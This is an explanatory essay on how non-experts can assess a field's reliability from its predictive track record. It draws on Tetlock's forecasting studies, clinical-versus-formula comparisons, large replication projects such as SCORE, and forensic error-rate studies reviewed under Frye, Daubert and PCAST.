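Suppose a straight line has a log probability of −30. Subtracting one for each of its two adjustable quantities gives a score of −32. A wiggly curve with twelve adjustable quantities might fit better, at −24, but it would score −36, so the line is likely to predict better.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes her theory after seeing part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If an observer can work out the Akaike scores of both theories, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If the observer does not know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted. Fitting a theory to data already seen can also be harmless, as when somebody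 measures a desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

Most philosophers who favour prediction now hold a weak form of the view, that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue. Douglas and Magnus think it can be a sign of different virtues in different cases. The weak form is enough for outsiders, who can check whether an eclipse came on the predicted day even when they cannot easily tell whether the theory overfits the data or whether a scientist chose it by a sound method.

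An outsider needs to know that the prediction was genuine. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, changes her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" the result she has already seen. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that researchers are less likely to have manipulated or invented data they accommodated than data they predicted. A theorist who has publicly committed herself to a result has an obvious motive to make sure it appears. The best predictions for an outsider are therefore ones that somebody else will check, using data the forecaster does not control.

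### When outsiders cannot see who is able

Economists have modelled the same problem as one of hidden ability. Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman (1996), in *The Positive Economics of Methodology*, ask how society should reward researchers who can choose whether to theorise before or after they see the evidence. Their work follows a model they published in 1992, in which outsiders cannot observe differences in scientists' ability. The order of theory and evidence would not matter if every theorist were equally good, but when theorists differ, a successful prediction helps outsiders work out who the good ones are.

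Suppose half the scientists in a field are able, and that when they have to predict results before seeing the data, able scientists are right 80% of the time and the others 20%. Then 80% of those who predict correctly are able. If they can look at the data first, everyone can produce a theory that fits, so only 50% of those whose theories fit are able.

Scientists may also know more about their own ability than the public does. If 60% of able scientists volunteer to make predictions but only 20% of the others do, then 75% of the volunteers are able before any results come in, and 92% of those who predict successfully are able. Refusing to predict is therefore some evidence that a scientist is less able, though a cautious scientist may refuse for better reasons.

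Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, extends this model and concludes that economists should usually look at the data before theorizing, which many of them would dislike. He agrees that making theorists commit themselves first weeds out bad theories ("Darwinian learning"), but people who look at the data first also learn from it ("statistical learning"). In one of his simulations, good theories can rule out the worst 98 of 100 ideas, while bad theories cannot rule out any. Letting theorists see the data first then makes the published ideas 30% worse. When the good theories can rule out only the worst 75, the two effects cancel out, and when they can rule out fewer than that, it is better to look first. Large datasets also favour looking first. Chen thinks that economics now has large datasets and theories of fairly similar quality.

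Chen may be right about how to find good ideas, but an outsider wants to know whose theories are good. In Chen's model, a requirement to predict first always makes a published theory more likely to be good. He also concedes, crediting Barnes, that prediction contests are open to everyone, while outsiders cannot see how peer review works.

Chen also describes a test of his own field, in which he and two colleagues compared stock-trading strategies from peer-reviewed finance articles with strategies found by mechanically searching old data. They compared the two groups on returns from after publication, which couldn't have been used to choose either group. The published strategies did no better than the mined ones. Chen infers that good theories are rare in that literature, and an outsider can follow that inference without having an opinion about financial theory.

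### Clinical judgement against statistical formulas

Psychologists have run a similar test on clinicians for more than 70 years. A clinician and a formula both predict something about the same people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a patient will respond to treatment. The clinician uses judgement, while the formula adds up a few numbers in a fixed way. The researchers then wait to see what happens. A fair test uses new cases, because a formula will look more accurate than it is on the patients researchers used to fit it.

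Paul Meehl, himself a clinical psychologist, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. In a later study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic using the results of a personality questionnaire. The average judge was right 62% of the time and the best judge 67%. A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

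In 2000, Grove and four colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were still more accurate when the clinicians were experienced, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews.

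An outsider choosing a clinician would normally look for experience and a long conversation with the patient, so these results are a warning about relying on such signs of expertise. Robyn Dawes, who doubted the expertise of mental health professionals, argued that clinicians are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. In one study he liked to cite, doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then always fatal. Their overall ratings of severity were almost useless for predicting how long the patients would live. But they had also rated individual features of each biopsy, and a formula that combined those ratings did predict survival.

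Meehl recognised that a clinician may know something the formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes every week, but a clinician who knows he has just broken his leg would predict that he won't. However, clinicians tend to find such exceptions too often, and people who are free to overrule a formula usually make its predictions less accurate.

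These studies test predictions, so they do not show that psychotherapy fails to help patients. Psychological research also produced the questionnaires and formulas. An outsider could reasonably conclude that psychologists had learned some useful things about measuring people, and that many practitioners were overconfident about what they could add.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. For a typical question, the expert gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a governing party losing seats, gaining them or keeping about the same number. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities to score.

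He found few signs that the experts forecast better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability. They beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but specialists forecast their own regions hardly any better than other experts who followed the news there. Crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did at least as well as the experts, and formal statistical models did considerably better. Events the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

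Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily predicted more accurately than those who explained everything with one big theory. Famous experts were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones. Appearing on television and sounding confident were therefore poor reasons for an outsider to trust an expert.

Many of the questions were about events several years away, which may be unpredictable. In later tournaments run for the US intelligence services, where most questions closed within about a year, Tetlock and his colleagues found amateurs who forecast consistently well. American weather forecasters are also well calibrated about the next day's rain, and they find out every day whether they were right. The poor results for political experts are still informative, because the experts could have shown that they did not know by giving each answer a probability of one third.

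### Excusing a miss

When Tetlock went back to experts whose confident forecasts had failed, many did not think they had been wrong. Some said the event had nearly happened, or would happen soon. Others said an outside shock had thrown off the forecast, or that they had been right to worry about the more dangerous possibility. Any of these might be true. But the experts were much less inclined to say that a correct forecast had nearly been wrong, and an outsider can look for the same lopsidedness in any field.

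A theory rarely implies a prediction by itself. It needs further assumptions, for instance that the instruments work, and after a miss its supporters can blame one of those. This makes a miss weaker evidence against the theory. Suppose the surprising prediction from earlier follows from the theory only if a further assumption holds, and that assumption has a 70% chance of being true. If it is false, the result is no likelier than it would be without the theory. The result then has a probability of about 65% if the theory is true. A miss now divides the odds that the theory is true by 2.7 instead of 9.5, while a success still multiplies them by about 13.

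Sometimes the excuse for a failed prediction is correct. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and astronomers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier said it would be. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for a planet in a particular place. By contrast, an old theory held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, some supporters of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, which gave nobody anything new to look for.

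When astronomers tested Einstein's prediction at the 1919 eclipse, they discarded one set of photographs from Brazil that seemed to contradict it, because they thought the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo considers this excuse legitimate, since there was separate evidence about the mirror, but Robert Hudson thinks the evidence for the damage was open to question. An outsider can seldom settle such an argument afterwards, so it is better to ask a community beforehand what would count as a miss and under what conditions it would withdraw the forecast. An occasional excuse is normal, but a community that needs one for nearly every forecast has a bad record, however good each excuse is.

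### Correct predictions of the wrong thing

A prediction tests a claim that outsiders doubt only if it depends on that claim. An astrologer can correctly predict exactly where Mars will be on a given night ten years from now because he uses astronomers' tables, but his success is no evidence that Mars affects people's marriages.

It can be difficult to tell whether a successful prediction supports the whole theory behind it. Ptolemy's astronomers predicted the positions of planets quite well for centuries while believing that everything went round the Earth. Their methods captured enough about how the planets appear to move to give good answers, but their picture of the universe was wrong. Adams and Le Verrier also relied on some false assumptions about Neptune when they predicted its position. The philosopher John Worrall makes the related point that data used to set an adjustable quantity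 in a theory can support one version of the theory over others without supporting the theory itself. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bands of light and dark in an experiment, but only if they already accept that light is a wave.

A successful prediction is better evidence for a disputed claim if people who reject the claim would have predicted something else. An astronomer who thinks astrology is nonsense can predict the position of Mars as well as an astrologer can, so getting it right doesn't support astrology. The 1919 measurements of starlight bending near the Sun were a better test of general relativity, because Newtonian gravity predicted a different amount of bending.

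The same caution applies to failed predictions. Tetlock's experts were poor at predicting particular events, but political scientists also make general claims, such as that some voting systems tend to produce more parties than others. An outsider can learn little about whether those general claims are true from bad forecasts of next year's coups.

### Slow fields and fields about the past

Some communities can't quickly produce a long record of scored predictions. A forecast about sea level in 2080 can't be scored in time to help anyone decide what to build now, and palaeontologists and historians study things that have already happened.

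But evidence about the past can be new to the people who predict it. In 1879 the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure argued from patterns in vowels that the ancestor of most European languages had contained sounds that were missing from all its known descendants. During the First World War, scholars worked out how to read Hittite, a related language on clay tablets from Turkey, and in 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that it had a consonant in several of the places where Saussure's theory required one. Theories about the sounds of dead languages seldom get such a test, and nobody in 1879 could have expected this one. An outsider still needs someone who reads Hittite to confirm the match, but can easily check that Saussure wrote decades before anyone could read the tablets.

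The palaeontologist Neil Shubin and his colleagues set out to find a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals. They worked out how old the rocks should be and what environment they should have formed in, then chose a site in Arctic Canada. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and wrist-like bones in its fins. The search took several expeditions, so it could easily have failed.

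A fact that is already known can also test a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein's theory explained it, and some philosophers count this as a prediction because they think he did not build the theory around it. Outsiders will find this hard to check because a theorist's reasoning is not public. Douglas and Magnus note that it is much harder to establish what somebody used in constructing a theory than whether the fact was known first. If the reasoning is in doubt, an outsider can treat the fact as one that the theorist accommodated and give it less weight.

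A community whose predictions take a long time to check can usually make some that can be checked sooner. Archaeologists can say what they expect to find before they dig, historians can do the same before an archive opens, and researchers in many fields can forecast which published findings will appear again when someone repeats the study. But the short-term questions may be easier than the long-term ones or require different skills. Economists who forecast next month's inflation well may still know little about what a tax will do over 30 years. The outsider has to judge how similar the questions are, and may need help from a specialist in a neighbouring field.

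## Using replication results to judge a whole field

An outsider can't learn how many of a field's findings are wrong by reading its journals, because nearly all published studies report success. In a sample of 200 social-science papers, about 90% of the results were statistically significant, meaning that results at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The journals could look much the same if half of those results were flukes. Since the early 2010s, groups of researchers have tried to replicate samples of published findings and counted how many held up.

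### The large projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported attempts to replicate 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The 270 researchers used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on each design, and registered their plans publicly before running the studies. Of the original studies, 97 had claimed a positive result. If all 97 results had been true and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did (36%). The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications. About a quarter of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with half of those about memory, perception and other cognitive subjects.

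*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) summarises two similar projects led by the economist Colin Camerer. His teams replicated the results of 11 of 18 laboratory experiments from two top economics journals (61%) and 13 of 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (62%). The New York Times (2026) reports that cancer biology researchers repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up.

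The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Some teams recruited new participants, while others tested the claim on existing data the original researchers had not used. When each paper was counted once, 49% replicated. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

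### Why the rate depends on who is counting

All these percentages count a replication as successful if it found a significant result in the original direction. The Open Science Collaboration also tried other definitions. Its replication teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated, 47% of the original effects fell within the replication's margin of error, and 68% of effects were significant when the researchers combined the old and new data. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to SCORE and got rates from 29% to 75%.

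The highest of these rates came from combining each original study with its replication. The researchers had picked the original studies because their results were positive, so this approach counts the result that got a claim into the sample as evidence for the claim. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, which counts a claim as a failure if the effect is real but much smaller than reported. An outsider who wants to know whether a teaching method has any effect should therefore use a different rate from one deciding whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost.

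The replication rate also depends on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. If a replication has 90% power to detect the reported effect, that effect is about 3.24 standard errors above zero, where a standard error measures the typical size of chance variation. If the true effect is half as large, it is 1.62 standard errors above zero. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero to count as significant, so the replication would detect the smaller effect only about 37% of the time.

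This makes the psychology result hard to interpret, but the most likely explanation is a mixture of false findings and exaggerated ones. Exaggeration alone could explain the success rate. If every original effect had been real but half as large as reported, roughly 40% of the replications would have succeeded, close to the actual rate. But many of the failures should then have been near misses, and the failed replications were instead spread out almost as they would be if there had been no effects to find.

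Later projects used larger samples for this reason. In Camerer's second project, when a replication failed at first, researchers collected more data until they had 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. SCORE's median power to detect the full original effect was 99.6%. By the same arithmetic, a study with that power has about a 63% chance of detecting an effect half as large, so some of the effects SCORE failed to replicate may be real.

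López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed SCORE's data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a finding replicated. Methods that combined the two while correcting for bias in the original found some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, but their estimates of its size were much closer to the replication's than to the original's. Readers can therefore sensibly start by assuming that the true effect is smaller than the published one.

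The choice of studies also makes it harder to apply a project's replication rate to a whole field. The three psychology journals published 488 articles in 2008, but the organisers offered only 158 to replication teams, who completed 100. Teams tended to pass over studies that needed macaques, brain scanners or people with autism. SCORE began with 3,900 papers chosen at random within the selected journals and finished with 164, and psychology's share rose from 24% to 35% because its studies were easier to match with a team. Nobody knows whether expensive studies replicate better than cheap ones. The projects also chose only positive results, some of which were statistically significant only by luck, so the replication rate would be below 100% even if every researcher in the field were honest.

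### Hidden differences and unfair comparisons

Critics of replication projects often say that the new study differed from the old one in some way that mattered. In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues complained that a replication had asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon, when the original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service. Tyner and colleagues give a harder case. If a study from 2009 showed people a picture of President Obama, a replication today could use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on which features of Obama the original claim was about, and the original researchers may not have specified them.

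Another group tested this objection on ten of the psychology studies whose original authors had disliked the replication design from the start. They revised the designs, had experts review them, and ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories with large samples. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.05 with the revised designs, and 0.04 with the old replication designs. Hidden differences may still explain particular failures, but the defects that the critics had identified explained very little in these ten cases.

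Objecting that a failed replication used different participants or conditions narrows the original claim, even when the objection is correct. If an effect appears only among students at one university in one year, the original paper was wrong to describe it as a fact about people. The objection also counts for less if the original researcher approved the replication's design and raised it only after seeing the result.

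Comparisons between fields are less reliable. In the first projects, 61% of experimental economics studies replicated, compared with 36% of psychology studies. But the economics figure came from 11 successes in 18 studies, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 83%, and the two projects chose their studies differently. In SCORE, psychology had a higher rate than economics, 49% against 42.5%. Education had the highest rate, 63%, but from only 13 papers. If all six of SCORE's disciplines had the same underlying rate, differences as large as these would arise by chance about three-quarters of the time.

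A field may also have a low replication rate because its researchers test unlikely ideas, and testing those produces more false leads than confirming what everybody expects. Tyner and colleagues say that nobody knows the ideal rate. Whether the field treats new findings as leads or as facts matters more than the rate itself. Psychology's problems are famous partly because psychologists measured them, and a field that hasn't measured its replication rate may be better or much worse.

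### Telling in advance which findings will hold

Replication is slow and expensive, so it would help if people could predict the results. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without doctorates in psychology short descriptions of 27 prominent social-science findings and asked them to predict which had replicated. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, and people who were also told how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a layperson's sense that a finding is implausible gives some information about whether it will replicate, but not much.

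Researchers do somewhat better. Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the price served as a forecast. Across 103 findings, the market forecasts were right 73% of the time, and a survey of the same traders was right 66% of the time. The traders were too optimistic, since the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and 49% did. Market forecasts of failure were more reliable than forecasts of success. Of the 31 findings forecast to fail, only three replicated, whereas about a third of those forecast to succeed did not.

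The same data support a simpler test based on the *p*-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the reported one if there is no real effect. Findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or below replicated 74% of the time, and those above it 28%. Someone who had predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. An outsider can usually apply this rule in a minute by finding the main *p*-value in the paper. In the Open Science Collaboration's results, surprising findings replicated less often, but the experience and expertise of the original team made hardly any difference, which suggests that credentials are a poor guide to whether a finding will replicate.

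SCORE's forecasts were similarly accurate. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Markets were right 73% of the time, and structured group discussions were right 68% of the time.

Computer predictions have been less consistent. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reported statistical models with about 70% accuracy. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that SCORE's three automated systems could not separate findings that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, then ran a public contest for automated forecasts. Forecasting 50% every time gives a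 Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). No team beat that score in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third.

Checks that take less work than replication are not a reliable substitute for it. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74%. But the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

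### Using the rate on a single new finding

Suppose a newspaper reports a new psychology experiment. An outsider can start with SCORE's replication rate for psychology, 49%, as a rough estimate of the chance that a typical published finding is real, which gives odds of about 0.96 to 1. The outsider then asks how this study differs from a typical one.

A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data, makes it harder to get a false positive by trying several analyses and reporting the best. In simulations published in 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that a few common practices of this kind could raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 60%.

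Assume that typical studies in the field have 50% power and a 10% false-positive rate, while the new one has 90% power and, because it is preregistered, a 5% rate. The odds become

$$0.96 \times \frac{0.90}{0.50} \times \frac{0.10}{0.05} \approx 3.5$$

or a probability of about 78%. A small study with 20% power and no preregistration would instead have odds of 0.96 × 0.20/0.50, or about 0.38, which is a probability of 28%.

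The powers and false-positive rates here are guesses. Sample size is especially easy to misuse. In the 2015 project, studies with larger samples were, if anything, slightly less likely to replicate. Researchers tend to use large samples when they are looking for small effects, so a sample of 500 may be more than large enough for one question and far too small for another. The outsider should also compare the registered plan with the paper, since researchers can register one analysis and report a different one. The *p*-value partly reflects the same things as sample size and preregistration, so adjusting for all three would count some evidence twice.

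The starting rate is uncertain too. Starting from the 36% from 2015 would give the preregistered study a probability of 67%, while the 62% from *Nature* and *Science* would give 85%. The Center for Open Science suspects that its contestants started from the wrong rate in the third round. In the first two rounds, 52% and 55% of claims had replicated, and the teams' forecasts may have stayed too close to those figures when the third round used health research, where the rate was 46%.

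A single replication can change the estimate more than most of these adjustments. Suppose it has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, and a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction if the claim is false. Success then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 36, raising the probability for a typical finding from 49% to 97%. Failure lowers it from 49% to 9%. But if the true effect is half the reported size, the replication has only a 37% chance of detecting it, and failure lowers the probability only to about 38%. Success is also weaker evidence than it seems for the original interpretation of the finding, because both studies may use the same faulty questionnaire or overlook the same alternative explanation.

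### How ordinary practitioners set the standard

Complaints about psychology's methods are much older than the replication projects. In 1962 Jacob Cohen showed that typical studies in one psychology journal had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked that journal's successor more than twenty years later, they found no improvement. Psychology had excellent statisticians throughout this time, so the knowledge was available.

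Part of the explanation may be that ordinary members do most of a field's reviewing, teaching and citing, so a paper spreads if it convinces them. Suppose a journal sends each paper to two reviewers and rejects it if either notices a certain statistical flaw. If 20% of the field would notice the flaw, both reviewers miss it 64% of the time, and an author who tries up to three such journals gets the paper published 95% of the time. If 80% would notice, the author succeeds 12% of the time. The odds depend on the share of the field that would notice the flaw, which a few brilliant critics barely change.

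Ignorance can't be the only cause, though. The traders in the prediction markets were mostly academics, and they picked out many of the findings that would fail to replicate. They had volunteered, so they may have been sharper than their colleagues, but some people in these fields evidently had doubts that the journals did not reflect. Using larger samples can also hurt a researcher's career. A psychologist who quadruples her samples may publish a quarter as many papers, and she competes for jobs with people who kept their samples small. Senior researchers who run laboratories face the same pressure because their staff need jobs.

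An outsider should judge a field by its ordinary papers and not by its most careful members, who are often the ones explaining its methods to the public. Outsiders can also look at what journals require, because a rule that authors must share their data works even when reviewers are careless. Many social-science journals have tightened such rules since 2018, so SCORE's figures may understate the reliability of recent work. Still, when independent teams checked 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025, they could fully reproduce the results of only 58% starting from the authors' final dataset, and 28% starting from the raw data (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026, *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*).

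## How courts check forensic science

When a prosecutor calls a fingerprint examiner, the judge has to decide whether the jury should hear the testimony. The judge may have studied no science since school and can't wait years for someone to repeat an experiment. American courts have made such decisions under written legal tests since 1923. Forensic examiners are a useful case because they train and certify one another, and for decades hardly anyone outside their fields checked their work.

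### From Frye to Kumho Tire

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington in 1922, wanted the jury to hear from William Marston, a psychologist who claimed to detect lies by measuring blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal the next year in a short opinion, which Lepore reprints in full in *Proving Frye as a Matter of Law, Science, and History*. The appeals judges admitted that it is hard to say when a technique stops being experimental. Their test, quoted in LSU Law's *The Frye Rule*, was whether the underlying principle had "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

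A judge can apply this test without knowing anything about blood pressure, but it amounts to counting specialists' opinions and has the weaknesses of any such count. *The Paradox Of Proof And Scientific Expertise* (Martini 2015) adds that consensus usually forms too slowly for a trial. A court may therefore reject a sound new method for years while still accepting an unsound old one.

In 1993 the Supreme Court heard a case brought by two families who blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts had reanalysed published studies and rejected the published conclusions, so they could hardly claim general acceptance. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, the Court took the case to decide what had become of the Frye test. It ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that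 the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, had replaced Frye in federal courts. It then suggested some questions for judges to ask:

- Can anyone test the technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have its supporters published it and submitted it to peer review?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

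Other fields also have rules about testing, error rates and controlling standards, so a judge can ask about these without first trusting the person in the witness box. Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted that judges could do this. He wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that other judges wouldn't either. A 2001 survey that Martini cites suggests he was right. The judges overwhelmingly supported their new role, but many lacked the scientific literacy for it, and they had particular trouble with falsifiability and error rates.

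The Court extended these questions to other experts in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre blew out and the vehicle overturned, killing one passenger and injuring others. The survivors' expert examined the tyre by sight and touch. He said misuse leaves at least two of four signs, and because he did not find two, he concluded the tyre was defective. His supporters argued that *Daubert* did not apply to him, because it covered only scientists and he relied on experience. The Court disagreed and noted that nothing in the record suggested other experts in the industry used his two-sign rule.

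Even if they had used it, this might not have helped him, because the Court observed that general acceptance does not show testimony to be reliable "where the discipline itself lacks reliability", and gave astrology and necromancy as examples. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Kumho Decision a Boon to Public* points out that the questions remain flexible. An expert who fails one of them may still testify, but should be ready to explain why the failure doesn't matter.

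Martini thinks these rules avoid the real question of who counts as an expert. He argues that courts call experts because judges can't evaluate the evidence, so it makes little sense to ask judges to evaluate the experts' methods. He would prefer to look for outward signs of expertise, though he admits that good ones are hard to find. But any sign that depends on a field's own opinion of its members will fail to rule out the astrologer. Martini also accepts that a judge can make basic checks, such as noticing when an expert contradicts himself. Asking whether anyone has tested examiners on samples with known answers seems almost as basic, and a judge can understand the reply without knowing how to compare two bullets.

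### The reports of 2009 and 2016

For years after Daubert, judges put such questions to injured plaintiffs' experts much more readily than to prosecutors' forensic examiners. Meanwhile, DNA tests were freeing people whom other forensic evidence had helped to convict. In the 1980s, Virginia juries convicted Keith Harward of murder and rape after dentists testified that his teeth had left the bite marks on the surviving victim. Six dentists in all attributed the marks to him. DNA later pointed to another man, and Harward left prison in 2016 after 33 years.

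At the request of Congress, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by a federal judge and a biostatistician investigated forensic science and reported in 2009. The committee concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. For most of the other methods, nobody had done the measurements, so the committee did not conclude that they failed. It called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem and recommended an independent federal institute to oversee the field, which Congress never created.

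In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) separated two things a court needs to know about a forensic method. A method has foundational validity if studies show that examiners can use it repeatably and accurately, with a known error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case can use it well and did so. Examiners who compare fingerprints, bullets or bite marks decide by eye whether two patterns are similar enough, with no fixed threshold. PCAST argued that the only way to establish the validity of such a method is to test examiners on many samples and see how often they are wrong.

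### Testing examiners on known answers

In a black-box study, researchers count only examiners' results and ignore how the examiners reach their decisions. The researchers collect prints from known fingers, or fire shots from known guns, and give examiners pairs to compare without saying which pairs share a source. Emily Rosa tested therapeutic touch in much the same way.

In many older firearms studies, examiners received a set of bullets and a set of samples from several guns, and every bullet matched one of the samples. Examiners could therefore work out some answers by elimination. In a better design, each comparison is separate from the others, and there may be no match.

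Examiners can answer that two items match (an identification), that they come from different sources (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive. The most worrying mistake is a false positive, an identification of items from different sources, because it can help convict an innocent person. PCAST left out inconclusive answers when it calculated false-positive rates.

| Study | False positives among definite answers | Rate | Upper 95% confidence bound |
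|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI study (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | about 1 in 600 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police study (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory study (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid but said its error rate was much higher than jurors were likely to expect. For decades, some examiners had testified that their error rate was zero. The error rate from the Miami-Dade study may be too high, because 35 of the 42 mistakes could have been clerical. Without them, the rate is 1 in 137.

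PCAST judged that firearms comparison fell short because it wanted at least two adequately designed studies from separate groups and found only one. Bite-mark comparison did far worse. The few small tests of it had usually found false-positive rates above 10%, sometimes far above. In another study, nearly 40 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and were first asked whether each showed enough to judge if it was a human bite, and they agreed unanimously on four.

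Fingerprint examiners have a colleague verify an identification. In the FBI study, no two examiners made the same false positive, which suggests that an independent second examiner would have caught all six. But verification is often less independent. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners, who knew the first examiner's answer, confirmed the match, as did an expert appointed by the court. Spanish police, who had doubted the match from the start, traced the print to an Algerian man.

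### What counts as a mistake

The firearms study shows how much an error rate depends on the way people calculate it. Each of 218 examiners made 15 comparisons of cartridge cases, the metal cases that a pistol ejects when it fires. Five of the 15 pairs came from the same gun and ten from different guns. (Two of the answers are missing from the results.)

| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
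|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Exclusion | 4 | 1,421 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

Among the definite answers about different guns, the false-positive rate was 22/1,443, or 1.5%. The true rate could be higher, since the examiners may have been lucky. The upper confidence bound is the rate *p* at which 22 or fewer mistakes would occur only 5% of the time:

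$$\sum_{k=0}^{22}\binom{1443}{k}p^k(1-p)^{1443-k}=0.05$$

This gives *p* ≈ 2.2%, or 1 in 46. At that rate, one would expect about 31 mistakes.

The error rate falls to 1.0% (22/2,178) if the 735 inconclusive answers count as correct, and rises to 35% (757/2,178) if they count as errors.

Critics of firearms evidence point out that an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have a perfect record if such answers counted as correct. Examiners usually know when they are taking part in a study, and can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" on hard pairs. Practitioners reply that some marks are too poor to judge, and that saying so is the right answer. An inconclusive answer also doesn't send anyone to prison. Some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun based only on differences in fine marks, which may explain why so many inconclusive answers concerned different guns.

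Both sides have a point, but a juror who hears that an examiner identified a gun doesn't have to settle the argument. The likelihood ratio needs only the share of all comparisons that ended in an identification:

$$\frac{1{,}075/1{,}090}{22/2{,}178} \approx 98$$

An identification therefore multiplies the odds that the gun fired the cartridge case by about 98. That is strong evidence, though far short of certainty. If police compared a cartridge case with 1,000 guns that had not fired it, they could expect about ten false identifications.

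Examiners gave inconclusive answers in 1% of the comparisons from the same gun and 34% of those from different guns. By the same calculation, an inconclusive answer on these figures divides the odds of a match by about 33, so a defendant whose gun produced one should want the jury to hear about it. This factor could be very different in a laboratory with a different policy on exclusions.

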